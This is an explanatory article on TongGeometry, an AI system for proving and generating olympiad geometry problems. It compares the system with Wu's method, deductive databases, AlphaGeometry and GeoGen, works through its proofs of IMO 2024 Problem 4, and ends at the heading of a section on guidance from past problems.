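# TongGeometry, a Chinese AI system that solves and proposes olympiad geometry problems

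## Olympiad geometry and the programs that came before

TongGeometry is a computer program that proves theorems of olympiad geometry and composes new ones. A team from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and Peking University spent two years on it. In December 2024 they posted a preprint describing the system, *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work on 26 January 2026, as Yang (2026) reported in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. According to the preprint, the name comes from the Chinese word *tong*, which stands for "general".

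The main olympiad here is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students that began in 1959. Each country sends up to six contestants, who face six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Judges grade a written proof for each problem out of seven points, so a correct guess without an argument earns almost nothing.

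Problem 4 of the 2024 contest is a fair example of the geometry. In triangle ABC, AB is the shortest side and BC the longest. The incentre I is the centre of the circle that touches all three sides from inside. Points X and Y lie on BC such that the line through X parallel to AC and the line through Y parallel to AB both touch this circle. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The task is to prove that the angles KIL and YPX add up to 180°.

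The claim has to hold for every triangle that fits the description, and there are no numbers to work out. Contestants mostly answer with a synthetic proof, which reasons directly about the figure's points, lines, circles and angles, without coordinates, and justifies each step by a known theorem. The style goes back to Euclid's *Elements*. Research mathematicians have largely stopped using it, and according to *Building geometry solvers for the IMO Grand Challenge* (2020) it is still used in contests like the IMO, where solvers take for granted many theorems that go far beyond Euclid's axioms.

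### Auxiliary constructions

The angles of a triangle ABC add up to 180°. The triangle alone gives no way to start a proof, because its angles are at three different corners. Drawing the line through A parallel to BC brings them together. Alternate angles at parallel lines are equal, so the angle at B reappears at A between AB and the new line, and the angle at C reappears on the other side, between AC and the new line. All three angles now lie side by side along a straight line, so they add up to 180°.

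The theorem does not mention that parallel line, so somebody had to think of it. The line is an auxiliary construction, which is a point, line or circle that a proof needs but the problem statement does not mention.

The official solution to the 2024 problem uses one too. Zhang and colleagues label it Z, the reflection of A through I. Both tangent lines in the problem pass through Z, because each is a side of the triangle reflected through I. Since K, L and I are the midpoints of AC, AB and AZ, the triangle LIK is a half-size copy of the triangle BZC, so the angle KIL equals the angle BZC. The rest of the proof uses two circles, one through B, X, Z and P and the other through C, Y, Z and P, and some angle chasing.

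Once Z is drawn, a patient student could finish the proof. Finding Z is harder because there are so many possible constructions. Ten points in general position give 45 midpoints, 120 circles through three points, and 630 new points where lines through pairs of them cross, for a total of 795 candidates from only three kinds of construction. Two additions in a row give more than 600,000 combinations and three give about half a billion, without counting the further options each new point creates. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's program AlphaGeometry, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) call auxiliary constructions the longest-standing subject of study in machine geometry, going back to the field's beginnings in 1959.

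Whether a theorem needs an auxiliary construction depends on the rules available to the prover. For example, a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The usual proof adds the midpoint of BC and compares the two halves. Pappus of Alexandria instead compared the triangle ABC with itself, read in the order ACB. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are congruent and the base angles are equal. A program needs an extra point for this theorem unless its rules allow Pappus's step. Any count of theorems that "require" auxiliary constructions therefore depends on the set of rules used.

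### Wu's method: geometry as algebra

In 1977 the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün found a way to prove geometry theorems with algebra instead of reasoning about the figure. His method assigns coordinates to every point, writes the hypotheses and the conclusion as polynomial equations, and uses repeated division to check whether the conclusion follows from the hypotheses.

Take, for example, the theorem that the diagonals of a parallelogram ABCD cross at a point E equally far from A and C. If A is at (0, 0), B at (*a*, 0) and C at (*c*, *d*), then D must be at (*c* − *a*, *d*). The variables *a*, *c* and *d* are free, and the coordinates of E, (*x*, *y*), depend on them.

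- E lies on AC, so *dx* − *cy* = 0.
- E lies on BD, so *d*(*x* − *a*) − (*c* − 2*a*)*y* = 0.
- The conclusion AE = EC becomes 2*cx* + 2*dy* − *c*² − *d*² = 0.

The method first puts the hypotheses into triangular form, in which each equation introduces one new dependent variable. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *x* and leaves *a*(2*y* − *d*) = 0, which introduces *y*. The first equation then introduces *x*. The division step multiplies the left side of the conclusion by *d* and replaces *dx* with *cy*, as the first hypothesis permits, which gives (*c*² + *d*²)(2*y* − *d*). Multiplied by *a*, this is a multiple of the triangular equation for *y*, so the remainder is zero and the theorem holds.

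The argument works only if the two multipliers, *a* and *d*, are nonzero, meaning the parallelogram has not collapsed onto a line. Wu's method produces such side conditions as it goes, whereas human authors often leave them unstated.

A schoolchild would prove the same theorem with a pair of congruent triangles, but no triangles appear in the algebra. Zhang and colleagues complain that the reduction steps have little meaning in terms of the diagram, so a reader learns that the theorem is true but not much about why. Their second complaint is the amount of computation. In theory the method can settle any statement of equality type, but the polynomials grow quickly with the number of points, and contest figures have many. When Trinh and colleagues ran an existing implementation on thirty past IMO problems, with 48 hours for each, it solved ten.

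### The deductive database: geometry as rules

The other tradition reasons directly about the figure. *A Deductive Database Approach to Automated Geometry Theorem Proving and Discovering* (Chou, Gao and Zhang, 2000) presents a program that stores geometric facts in a database, such as that three points lie on a line or that two segments have equal length. It also has a fixed list of rules for deriving new facts from known ones. For instance, if AB is parallel to CD and CD is parallel to EF, then AB is parallel to EF. The program applies its rules to every set of facts that matches them, adds the results to the database and repeats until a full pass yields nothing new.

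Computer scientists call this forward chaining, because it works from the premises towards the goal. It doesn't actually need a goal, since it derives every fact that the rules can reach from the given figure. A theorem counts as proved if it is among those facts.

The practical difficulty is the number of facts to store. Four points on a circle can be listed in 24 orders, and ten points on one line form 120 collinear triples. Chou, Gao and Zhang introduced what they called a structured database, in which one entry, such as a line with all the points on it, replaces many. In their experiments, this could shrink the database by a factor of a hundred. On 160 test figures, the program found most of the well-known properties and often produced unexpected results, some possibly new. Its proofs were generally short and stayed in geometric terms.

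By using deductive databases, these programs gave up the guarantee that a decision procedure offers. Baeta and Quaresma (2023) note in *Towards a geometry deductive database prover* that their own re-implementation is not a decision procedure, since the number of theorems it proves depends on which rules its builder chose. If such a program halts without reaching the goal, the statement may be false, the rules may be too weak, or the figure may lack a point needed for the proof.

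The last of these is the serious one, because deduction rules only relate objects that are already present. A program given only a triangle and a rule about parallel lines can't derive the angle sum, because the figure has no parallel lines for the rule to act on. Chou, Gao and Zhang knew this and worked on ways to add auxiliary points. Trinh and colleagues count 18 handwritten recipes from Chou and co-workers, alongside 75 deduction rules. One recipe applies when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, and extends AO beyond O by its own length to a new point C. A recipe like this records a trick that geometers have already noticed, and it doesn't help with a figure that needs a different trick.

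### AlphaGeometry: learning what to add

A neural network might learn to suggest constructions if it had enough examples, but machine-readable proofs by humans are scarce. Zhang and colleagues put the two most widely used collections, Metamath and Mathlib, at fewer than 60,000 theorems combined, across all of mathematics. General-purpose proof languages also contain very little olympiad geometry. AlphaGeometry, which researchers at Google DeepMind and New York University published in *Nature* in January 2024, works around the shortage by generating its own theorems.

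First, a sampler builds a figure one object at a time, choosing each construction uniformly at random from a permitted list that includes intersections, incentres and points at a given angle. Building in sequence ensures that the premises never contradict each other. The sampler uses no human problems as a guide. Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly a billion sets of premises this way.

A symbolic engine then deduces whatever it can from each figure. Half of the engine is a deductive database (DD), following the work of Chou, Gao and Zhang, that applies fixed if-then rules. Olympiad proofs often add and subtract many angles or multiply many ratios, which such rules handle badly, so the other half uses algebraic reasoning (AR). AR writes each equality of angles as a linear equation in the directions of lines, and each equality of ratios as a linear equation in the logarithms of lengths. It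 then finds what follows from these equations by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations.

Suppose four segments have lengths *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, with *p* : *q* = *q* : *r* and *s* : *r* = *p* : *s*. Taking logarithms, the first equation puts log *q* halfway between log *p* and log *r*, and the second puts log *s* at the same point. So *q* = *s*, and AR passes this equality back to DD, which may now be able to apply another rule. The combined method, called DD+AR, alternates between the two until neither finds anything new.

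Each figure now has a large web of facts deduced from it, and each fact is a potential theorem. To turn one into a clean problem, the program traces it back through the steps that led to it, keeps the premises it depends on and drops the rest. For the algebraic steps, this requires a separate optimisation task to find the smallest set of input equations that combine into the output. The result is a set of premises, a conclusion and a proof.

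The whole approach depends on the next step, which identifies auxiliary constructions. For example, the random figure might contain a triangle ABC, the feet D and E of two of its altitudes, and the point H where those altitudes cross. The engine deduces that HA is perpendicular to BC, using D and E in its proof. But the theorem can be stated without them, by defining H as a point for which HB is perpendicular to AC and HC is perpendicular to AB. The program compares what the proof used with what the statement needs, and moves the difference, D and E, from the premises into the proof as auxiliary constructions. No human or heuristic has to suggest these points, because they were already in the random figure and the program removes them from the problem only after the proof exists.

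Many of these auxiliary points turn out to be unnecessary. To remove them, the program discards each subset in turn, reruns DD+AR on what remains and keeps the smallest version that still yields the conclusion.

Trinh and colleagues ran this process on 100,000 processor workers for 72 hours and obtained roughly 500 million proofs. Removing duplicates left 100 million, of which only 9 million contain an auxiliary construction. Only about one synthetic proof in two thousand is longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof for the thirty test problems. The longest has 247 steps and two auxiliary constructions. None of the thirty test problems appeared among the 100 million, which rules out the simplest kind of memorisation. It also suggests that the random figures missed much of olympiad geometry.

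The language model is small by current standards, with 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 symbols. Each training example is one line of text containing the premises, the conclusion and the proof, in that order, and the model learns to continue the line. Because the proof now includes the auxiliary constructions, the model learns to write those too. It trains first on all 100 million proofs, 91% of which are pure deduction, and then again on the 9 million with constructions. AlphaGeometry solved fewer problems without the first stage, even though the engine does all the deducing at test time. Trinh and colleagues take this to mean that suggesting good constructions depends on learning what the engine can prove without them, a dependence on the rules that Pappus's proof also illustrates.

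AlphaGeometry solves a problem by alternating between the engine and the language model. In the paper's toy example, the engine starts with a triangle ABC in which AB = AC and tries to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. It can't deduce this from the original figure, so the language model adds one construction, the midpoint D of BC. The engine then runs again on the larger figure. Now BD = DC, so the triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, and the goal follows. If the proof had still failed, the model would have proposed another construction, and the loop would have continued until the engine proved the goal or reached the limit of 16 rounds. AlphaGeometry's solution to the third problem of the 2015 IMO used three added points.

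The model's suggestions are uncertain, so AlphaGeometry pursues many at once. In each round, the model generates 32 alternatives from every partial solution, and AlphaGeometry keeps the 512 that the model rates most probable. This ranking doesn't estimate how far a partial solution is from the goal. The search also takes a lot of computing power, with four graphics processors for the model and a shared pool of 10,000 ordinary processors for the engine. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 problems. A year later, Google DeepMind described a stronger successor in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025).

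The thirty problems represent only part of IMO geometry. AlphaGeometry's input language covers about 75% of the contest's non-combinatorial geometry problems and cannot express geometric inequalities.

Traceback also works on finished solutions, and there it produced a small discovery. In its translated form, the first problem of the 2004 IMO asks for a proof that three points P, B and C lie on a line, and one of its premises makes another point, O, the midpoint of BC. AlphaGeometry's proof never used that premise, so the theorem holds for other positions of O as well. (The original problem also wants P to lie between B and C, which the general version does not guarantee.)

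AlphaGeometry's data generator already produced theorems in very large numbers. Its developers used them as training data and did not search them for contest problems. Most would have made poor contest problems anyway, because their figures lack the symmetry that human authors like, which the sampler did not favor. Zhang and colleagues argue that the generator was not designed to measure the space of olympiad geometry and so left much of it unexplored, and they blame this for the problems AlphaGeometry failed to solve.

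### GeoGen: proposing without proving

Patrik Bak built GeoGen, an earlier program designed to write contest problems, for a master's thesis in 2020. It starts from a simple configuration such as a triangle, keeps adding points, lines and circles, and looks for facts that hold in the resulting figure.

GeoGen tests a suspected fact numerically, by drawing the same configuration several times with random coordinates and checking whether the fact holds in each drawing. If three lines pass through one point in five such drawings, coincidence is very unlikely. The check gives strong evidence and takes almost no computation, but it does not prove the fact, and a contest cannot use a problem for which nobody has a proof. Zhang and colleagues therefore call GeoGen a "theorem guesser" that cannot construct the auxiliary objects a rigorous proof would need.

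The label is a little unfair, because GeoGen does include a prover, which Bak used as a filter. The prover is fast but uses only fairly simple arguments, so GeoGen discards any fact it proves as too easy for an olympiad. A separate score then ranks the remaining facts by criteria that Bak drew from years of writing geometry problems. GeoGen therefore has no proofs of the problems it keeps, and a person has to find them.

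Bak used GeoGen in creating Problem 4 of the 2022 IMO. Two GeoGen problems had already reached the 2020 IMO shortlist, from which the contest's jury chooses problems. One appeared exactly as the program had stated it, and the other in a more general form that emerged only after somebody had solved the original.

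## How the deduction engine proves a theorem

TongGeometry's symbolic engine takes as input a sequence of commands that build a figure, each adding an object to those already in place. Two such commands appear in the proofs that Zhang and colleagues publish for Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO. `ExtendEqual(A, I)` continues the segment AI beyond I by its own length and puts a new point at the end. `IntersectLineLine(X, e, Y, f)` puts a new point where the lines Xe and Yf cross.

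Contest problems rarely come in this form. The 2024 problem describes X as a point on BC such that the line through X parallel to AC touches the incircle. This gives a condition on X but no method for drawing it. One method is to mark the point E where the incircle touches AC, take the opposite point e on the circle, and draw the tangent at e, which meets BC at X. Both printed proofs use E and e, along with F and f, the matching pair for the side AB. The problem statement mentions none of these four points, so they are also auxiliary constructions, but they were in the figure before the search for a proof began. Zhang and colleagues list the translation from ordinary language among the system's limitations. Problem writers often hide a simple construction behind a constraint, and how to convert such problems correctly is still an open question.

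Once the figure exists, the engine reasons by forward chaining until its rules yield no new facts. It has to stop because a figure with finitely many points allows only finitely many facts of each type. *A Rule Based Theorem Prover* (2023) calls the final collection of facts the fix-point of the figure.

### Facts and reasons

The engine outputs a numbered list of facts, each followed by the facts it depends on. The two printed proofs contain nine types of fact.

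| Type | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `eqangle` | `(AIK, PZC)` | angle AIK equals angle PZC |
| `eqcircle` | `(None, CPY, None, PYZ)` | the circle through C, P and Y is also the circle through P, Y and Z |
| `eqline` | `(Yf, Zf)` | Yf and Zf are the same line, so Y, Z and f are collinear |
| `contri` | `(AFI, ZfI)` | the triangles are congruent |
| `simtri` | `(ACZ, AKI)` | the triangles are similar |
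| `cong` | `(AI, IZ)` | the segments have equal length |
| `eqratio` | `(AC, AK, AZ, AI)` | AC : AK = AZ : AI |
| `midp` | `(I, AZ)` | I is the midpoint of AZ |
| `perp` | `(AEI)` | the angle at E is a right angle |

"None" apparently stands in for a centre that the figure doesn't contain. Treating four concyclic points as two names for one circle also fits the structured database of Chou, Gao and Zhang, which stores each circle and all its points in a single entry.

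Most of the steps apply theorems taught in school. Line 1 of the first proof shows that two triangles are congruent, using two sides and the angle between them. Line 25 reads `eqcircle (None, CPY, None, PYZ) because eqangle (PCY, PZY)`, which means that C, Y, Z and P lie on one circle because angles PCY and PZY are equal. Line 29 uses the converse to get a new pair of equal angles from the circle.

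The 33 lines of this proof fall into layers. Lines 1 to 6 rest only on facts numbered 0, lines 7 to 12 each also use one of the first six lines, lines 13 to 18 each also use one of the second six, and the goal is in the ninth layer. One would expect this order from a program that works in rounds, although the longer proof isn't sorted as neatly.

Zhang and colleagues don't explain the number 0. Some facts with this label are immediate, such as AI = IZ when a command has just made them equal. Others are harder to verify, such as the equality of the angles FEe and YCP, which line 15 relies on. Checking this by hand requires noticing that FE is perpendicular to AI and Ee to AC, that AI bisects the angle at A, and that A, B, C and P lie on one circle. Presumably the engine had derived such facts at an earlier stage and left their proofs out of the printout. The full argument is therefore longer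 than 33 steps, and this count isn't comparable with those of a program that prints everything.

### Full angles

A full angle is an ordered pair of lines, measured by turning the first line counterclockwise until it is parallel to the second. A half-turn brings a line back to its own direction, so 180° counts as 0°. If the full angle from line *l* to line *m* is 50°, then the one from *m* to *l* is 130°, which is the same as −50°. School geometry measures angles between rays, so two crossing lines make two different angles, say 50° and 130°, and a proof has to distinguish between them.

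*Proving olympiad geometry theorems on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) formally defines the full angle from *l* to *m* as equal to the one from *u* to *v* if a single rotation makes *l* parallel to *u* and *m* parallel to *v*. The full angle from *l* to *m* plus the full angle from *m* to *n* equals the full angle from *l* to *n*, wherever the three lines lie.

Full angles are useful for circles. Suppose A, B and C lie on a circle and angle ACB is 50°. For a fourth point D on the circle, angle ADB is also 50° if D is on the same side of AB as C, but 130° if it is on the other side. Textbook geometry needs two cases here. Suppose the turn from CA to CB is 50° counterclockwise. With D on the far side, the turn from DA to DB is 130° clockwise, or −130°. These turns differ by a half-turn, so they are the same full angle and one rule covers both cases.

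The convention is easy to miss. In July 2025, a user of the forum for Lean, a proof assistant that checks every logical step of a proof, started a discussion now titled *AlphaGeometry doesn't have a secure foundation* (2025). The user claimed that AlphaGeometry's database contained false rules, and gave this rule about four points on a circle as an example. The rule is false for ordinary angles. Two days later the user acknowledged having misread the engine's notion of equal angles, but maintained a second criticism about drawn figures.

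### Problem 4, step by step

I is the incentre of triangle ABC, AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The tangents to the incircle parallel to AC and AB meet BC at X and Y. The goal is to prove that the ordinary angles KIL and YPX add up to 180°.

From here on, ∠KIL means the full angle from the line KI to the line IL. For full angles, 180° counts as 0°, so the goal becomes ∠KIL = −∠YPX. Reversing an angle changes its sign, so Zhang and colleagues write the goal as ∠KIL = ∠XPY. One of TongGeometry's language models supplies the missing point Z, the reflection of A in I.

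Z lies on both tangent lines, because a half-turn about I carries A to Z and the lines AC and AB onto the tangents through X and Y.

The engine then derives the two circles. The points A, B, C and P lie on one circle, so ∠PCB = ∠PAB. Z lies on line PA and AB is parallel to ZY, so ∠PAB = ∠PZY. Y lies on BC, so ∠PCB = ∠PCY. Hence ∠PCY = ∠PZY, and C, Y, Z and P are concyclic. In the same way, ∠PBX = ∠PAC = ∠PZX, so B, X, Z and P are concyclic.

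Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, finishes with a short chain of equalities in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024). K, L and I are midpoints, so KI is parallel to CZ and IL to ZB. It follows that

- ∠KIL = ∠CZB, by the parallels,
- ∠CZB = ∠CZP + ∠PZB, splitting the angle at the line PZ,
- ∠CZP = ∠CYP and ∠PZB = ∠PXB, by the two circles,
- ∠CYP = ∠XYP and ∠PXB = ∠PXY, because B, X, Y and C are on one line.

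This leaves ∠PXY + ∠XYP, a turn from PX to XY followed by a turn from XY to YP. The two turns add up to ∠XPY, which was the goal.

The engine's first proof takes much the same route, with more small steps. It proves that the triangles AFI and ZfI are congruent in order to show that Z is on the tangent through Y. The right angle at F then gives a right angle at f. Line 19 is `eqline (Yf, Zf) because eqangle (IFf, YfZ)`, and it also uses the fact that F, I and f are collinear. The angle IFf is therefore zero, and so is the angle YfZ, which means that Yf and Zf are the same line. Lines 25 and 27 contain the two circles. The last line, `eqangle (KIL, XPY) because eqangle (AIK, PYX), eqangle (AIL, PXY)`, splits the angle KIL at the line AI, which is the same line as PZ.

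Chen calls Z "the most important point to add" because it removes K and L from the problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, few documented solutions existed when they trained the models. They also say they noticed only afterwards that Z matches point A′ in the official solution, published in the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Problems with Solutions* (2024). They asked Xianbang Wang, who had won a gold medal at that year's contest, to assess both of TongGeometry's proofs, and he judged them correct.

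### The same point defined in another way

The second proof has 46 lines and starts from a different command, which defines Z as the intersection of the two tangent lines, Xe and Yf. This definition makes true what the first proof had to show about the tangents, but it no longer places Z on AI or I halfway between A and Z.

The engine recovers the first of these with another zero angle. Because angles IeZ and IfZ are right angles, I, Z, e and f lie on a circle (line 5), so ∠ZIe = ∠Zfe (line 7). From the original figure, ∠AIe = ∠Yfe. Subtracting one equality from the other gives ∠AIZ = ∠YfZ (line 12). ∠YfZ is zero because Y, f and Z are collinear, so A, I and Z are collinear too (line 21). The engine then uses a pair of congruent triangles to show that AI = IZ, and concludes that I is the midpoint of AZ (line 27).

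After that, the two proofs continue in the same way. The similar triangles that relate K and L to Z appear at lines 5 and 6 of the short proof and lines 34 and 35 of the long one, and the two circles follow immediately. Much of the difference in length comes from proving that the intersection point is the reflection.

### Doing without algebra

AlphaGeometry's engine adds and subtracts angles in a separate algebraic component, which TongGeometry drops. Zhang and colleagues call AlphaGeometry's engine "both redundant and suboptimal" and write that they redesigned and optimised the deductive database method. Their evidence is that their engine alone solves 18 of the 30 IMO benchmark problems, while AlphaGeometry's solves 14. They don't list their rules or identify what was redundant. By comparison, *Newclid* (Sicca, Xia and colleagues, 2024), which describes a rebuilt version of AlphaGeometry's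 engine, numbers every rule from 1 to 69.

The printed proofs give a partial answer, because some of their lines do simple arithmetic with angles. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) quotes one such rule. If the angle from *l*₁ to *l*₂ equals the angle from *m*₁ to *m*₂, and the angle from *l*₁ to *l*₃ equals the one from *m*₁ to *m*₃, then the angle from *l*₂ to *l*₃ equals the one from *m*₂ to *m*₃. A deductive database can use such a rule to subtract angles without equations.

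The rule takes a lot of computation because the program has to look for matching pairs of facts. In their own engine, Duan and colleagues replaced it with substitution of equals for equals and a rule that needs only one fact: if the angle from *l*₁ to *l*₂ equals the angle from *m*₁ to *m*₂, then the angle from *l*₁ to *m*₁ equals the one from *l*₂ to *m*₂. TongGeometry's redesign may save computation in similar ways, but Duan and colleagues note that its technical details remain unreported.

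The nine fact types in the table can't express that one angle is twice another unless the figure also contains a line that halves the larger angle. An algebraic component can express this without the extra line, because it can store any linear equation between the directions of lines. Either TongGeometry has further fact types, or it relies on its auxiliary constructions to supply the angle bisectors.

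### What a proof takes from the drawing

The last line of TongGeometry's proof doesn't quite finish the problem, because two ordinary angles can give the same full angle either by being equal or by adding up to 180°, depending on which way each one turns. Zhang and colleagues call the two forms of the goal equivalent without explanation. Chen fills this gap by noting that B, X, Y and C lie on the line in that order and Z is on the far side of BC from A, so the angles must add up to 180°.

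The official solution is even more careful and begins by locating Z. BC is the longest side, so the angle at A is more than 60°, and PB is therefore longer than the radius of the circle through A, B and C. PI has the same length as PB, and half of AP can't exceed the radius, so PI is more than half of AP. Hence AI is less than half of AP, and Z lies between A and P. The International Mathematical Olympiad's problem committee had added the condition AB < AC < BC to reduce the number of cases. Without it, Z could also lie beyond P or coincide with P. Full angles handle a point beyond P without a separate case. But both of TongGeometry's proofs use angles at the line PZ, which doesn't exist if Z and P coincide, and neither printed proof shows that they are different points.

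The second proof contains a smaller example. Line 9 shows that triangles PZe and PZf are congruent because Ze = Zf and Pe = Pf. Line 18 concludes that ∠PZe = ∠fZP, with the letters of the second angle reversed because the triangles are mirror images. The equal lengths don't prove this, because they would also hold if e and f were the same point, and then the conclusion would generally be false. The engine also needs the fact that e and f are different points, which its printed reasons leave out.

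AlphaGeometry gives every point in a drawing numerical coordinates and uses them to work out what the symbols don't determine. Sicca and colleagues found that its code checks whether the corners of two triangles run in the same direction. The check was hidden inside the rules for congruence and similarity and never appeared in the proofs, so they made it an explicit condition. Their engine still needs the drawing to tell an incentre from an excentre, the centre of a circle that touches one side of the triangle from outside and the extensions of the other two. The engine describes an incentre as a meeting point of lines that bisect the triangle's angles, and in full angles that description also fits an excentre.

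Some uses of a drawing are harmless. *Aristotle* (2025) presents Yuclid, a fast engine of the AlphaGeometry type, which first lists the rule applications whose premises and conclusions hold numerically in the figure and only then starts deducing. If the rules are correct, a bad drawing can make this filter miss a step but can't make a false step valid. When the drawing supplies a premise, however, the proof covers only figures that agree with the drawing on that point, and the program may have chosen the drawing at random. In a passage that circulated in the Lean forum discussion, Sicca and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry's proof of Problem 2 of the 2009 IMO as an extreme case, saying its correctness "depends on a choice made at random". Duan and colleagues report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 announced IMO proofs is wrong. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) points out that nobody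 has formally proved AlphaGeometry's engine sound, meaning that it can derive only true statements, so human experts often have to review its output.

A missing premise of this kind doesn't usually make the theorem false. Moving the points slightly doesn't change any orientation, so the proof also works for all nearby figures. If the figure is built from midpoints, reflections and intersections of lines, an equality between angles or lengths becomes a polynomial equation in the coordinates of the free points, as in Wu's method. A polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere, so the equality holds in every figure where its terms are defined. The printed proof may still cover only some of those figures, which matters in a contest because the jury marks the proof.

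It is uncertain whether TongGeometry relies on a drawing in the same way. In *LeanGeo*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) list it with AlphaGeometry among systems whose reliance on graphical verification can lead to unsound reasoning. They don't point to a faulty TongGeometry proof. Zhang and colleagues don't describe a numerical check, though the unexplained step from line 9 to line 18 is consistent with one.

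Song and colleagues' own example supports less than it seems to their objection that ordinary proofs and engines like AlphaGeometry's treat only one of the orders in which the points can fall. Two circles with centres O₁ and O₂ meet at K and B, a line through B meets them again at A and C, and the task is to show that the triangles KO₁O₂ and KAC are similar. The proof compares angles at the circumference with angles at the centre, and in full angles that comparison is the same in every order. The objection has more force for conditions that full angles can't express, such as which side of a line a point is on.

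The alternative is to state every such condition and have a proof assistant check it. *Euclean* (2026) translates contest problems into Lean's standard mathematical library, where even "triangle ABC" needs an explicit assumption that the three points aren't on one line. Readers then have to trust only Lean's small, well-tested core instead of a custom geometry program, but this approach takes a good deal of extra work. Song and colleagues assembled 122 geometry problems in Lean in 2025 and supplied checked proofs for 43, including two from the IMO. To keep the case distinctions manageable, they hand the routine ones to an external solver, whose answers Lean does not yet verify.

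## How the search generates billions of problems with proofs

TongGeometry's engine can deduce without a goal, so it can also produce new problems, as long as a separate tree search keeps drawing figures for it. The root of the tree is an empty canvas, each branch adds one construction, and each node is the figure produced by the constructions leading to it.

After each addition, the engine runs until it can derive no new facts, and the program treats the derived facts as possible goals. Like AlphaGeometry's traceback, it follows each fact back through its proof to the constructions. Any construction that the proof uses but the statement doesn't need is an auxiliary. TongGeometry keeps a fact if its proof uses at least one auxiliary, and divides the problem into context (the given figure), goal and auxiliaries.

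Every problem comes with a proof because the program only considers facts it has already derived. Duan and colleagues describe TongGeometry's generation as similar to GeoGen's. This is true of the drawing part, where both programs add objects to a figure and look for facts that hold in it, but GeoGen's problems don't come with proofs.

### The nine-point example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a fact about altitudes. In an acute triangle ABC, let D, E and F be the feet of the altitudes from A, B and C, and let H be the orthocentre, where the altitudes meet. Let Oₐ be the centre of the circle through B, C and H, and let N be the centre of the circle through D, E and F. TongGeometry found that N is the midpoint of the segment AOₐ.

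The explanation that Zhang and colleagues give uses one more point, O, the centre of the circle through A, B and C. Suppose the search had drawn all of these and also the centroid G, where the lines from the corners to the midpoints of the opposite sides meet. Backward tracing would sort the objects like this:

| Object | Needed for the statement | Used in the proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes | context |
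| D, E, F | yes, to draw N | yes | context |
| H | yes, to draw Oₐ | yes | context |
| N, Oₐ | yes, the goal mentions them | yes | context |
| O | no | yes | auxiliary |
| G | no | no | dropped |

The proof begins with H′, the mirror image of H in BC. The angles CBH and CAH are equal, because both are 90° minus the triangle's angle at C. Reflection turns CBH into CBH′, and H′ lies on the line AH, so the angles CBH′ and CAH′ are also equal. Hence H′ lies on the circle through A, B and C. The same argument works for the mirror images of H in the other two sides.

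D is halfway between H and H′, and E and F are halfway between H and the other two images. Shrinking the circle ABC by half towards H therefore gives a circle through D, E and F, and its centre N is the midpoint of H and O. Geometers call this circle the nine-point circle because it also passes through the midpoints of the three sides and the points halfway from H to each corner.

The circle through B, C and H′ is the circle ABC, and its mirror image in BC is the circle through B, C and H. So Oₐ is the mirror image of O in BC.

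Zhang and colleagues leave the last step to the reader. AH′ is a chord of the circle ABC at right angles to BC, so its midpoint is at the same height above BC as O. H′ is as far below BC as H is above it, so AH is twice the height of O. OOₐ is also twice the height of O. AH and OOₐ are therefore equal and parallel, so A, H, Oₐ and O form a parallelogram. Its diagonals, AOₐ and HO, share the midpoint N.

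With A = (0, 3), B = (−1, 0) and C = (2, 0), the orthocentre H is (0, 2/3), the circumcentre O is (0.5, 7/6) and Oₐ is (0.5, −7/6). The midpoints of AOₐ and HO are both (0.25, 11/12). The feet of the altitudes are (0, 0), (14/13, 18/13) and (−0.7, 0.9), and each is at a squared distance of 130/144 from (0.25, 11/12).

Whether O is auxiliary depends on how the search drew the figure. If the search had drawn Oₐ as the mirror image of O in BC, the statement would need O, and the table would put O in the context. The same theorem would then be an easier problem, because the contestant would have the useful point from the start. The proof given here is for human readers, and the engine's proof may differ.

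### Objects that a proof uses but doesn't need

TongGeometry's printed solution to Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO shows how backward tracing can go wrong. Line 26 of the shorter proof is the equality of angles CYP and XYP, and both reasons printed for it involve Z, the added point. But C, X and Y all lie on BC, so the two angles are the same. A generator that relied on this trace would record a problem that needs an auxiliary point, even though there is nothing to prove. In the longer proof, the same equality is numbered 0, which marks facts that the engine treats as known.

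AlphaGeometry has two defences against this, the first of which is in the traceback. Suppose the engine has found that *a* = *b*, *b* = *c* and *c* = *d*, and also that *a* = *d* by another route. AlphaGeometry searches these equalities for the shortest chain between *a* and *d*, so *b* and *c* don't enter the proof. Finding the shortest route is harder when several points lie on one line or circle, because many combinations of known facts can establish the same result. Finding the smallest combination is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the figures grow, so Trinh and colleagues use a greedy approximation.

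The second defence is AlphaGeometry's pruning of finished problems. AlphaGeometry tries every subset of the auxiliary points, so a problem with ten of them can take up to 1,023 trials. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* replaces this with a method that needs only ten trials. It goes through the points one at a time, starting with those that no other point depends on, and discards each one that the engine doesn't need to find a proof. Every point left at the end is necessary, although removing points in a different order might have left fewer.

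TongGeometry's tracing should be simpler than AlphaGeometry's in one respect, because its engine has no algebraic component and so doesn't need the optimisation task that finds which equations combine into a result. It is unclear how thoroughly the generator then checks that the auxiliaries are necessary. *Seed-Prover* (2025) is a little more explicit about Seed-Geometry, the successor that ByteDance's Seed team built on TongGeometry. It states that backward tracing identifies the "minimum dependency relations" in a figure, but it doesn't describe a second run without the auxiliary points.

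### Guidance from 196 past problems

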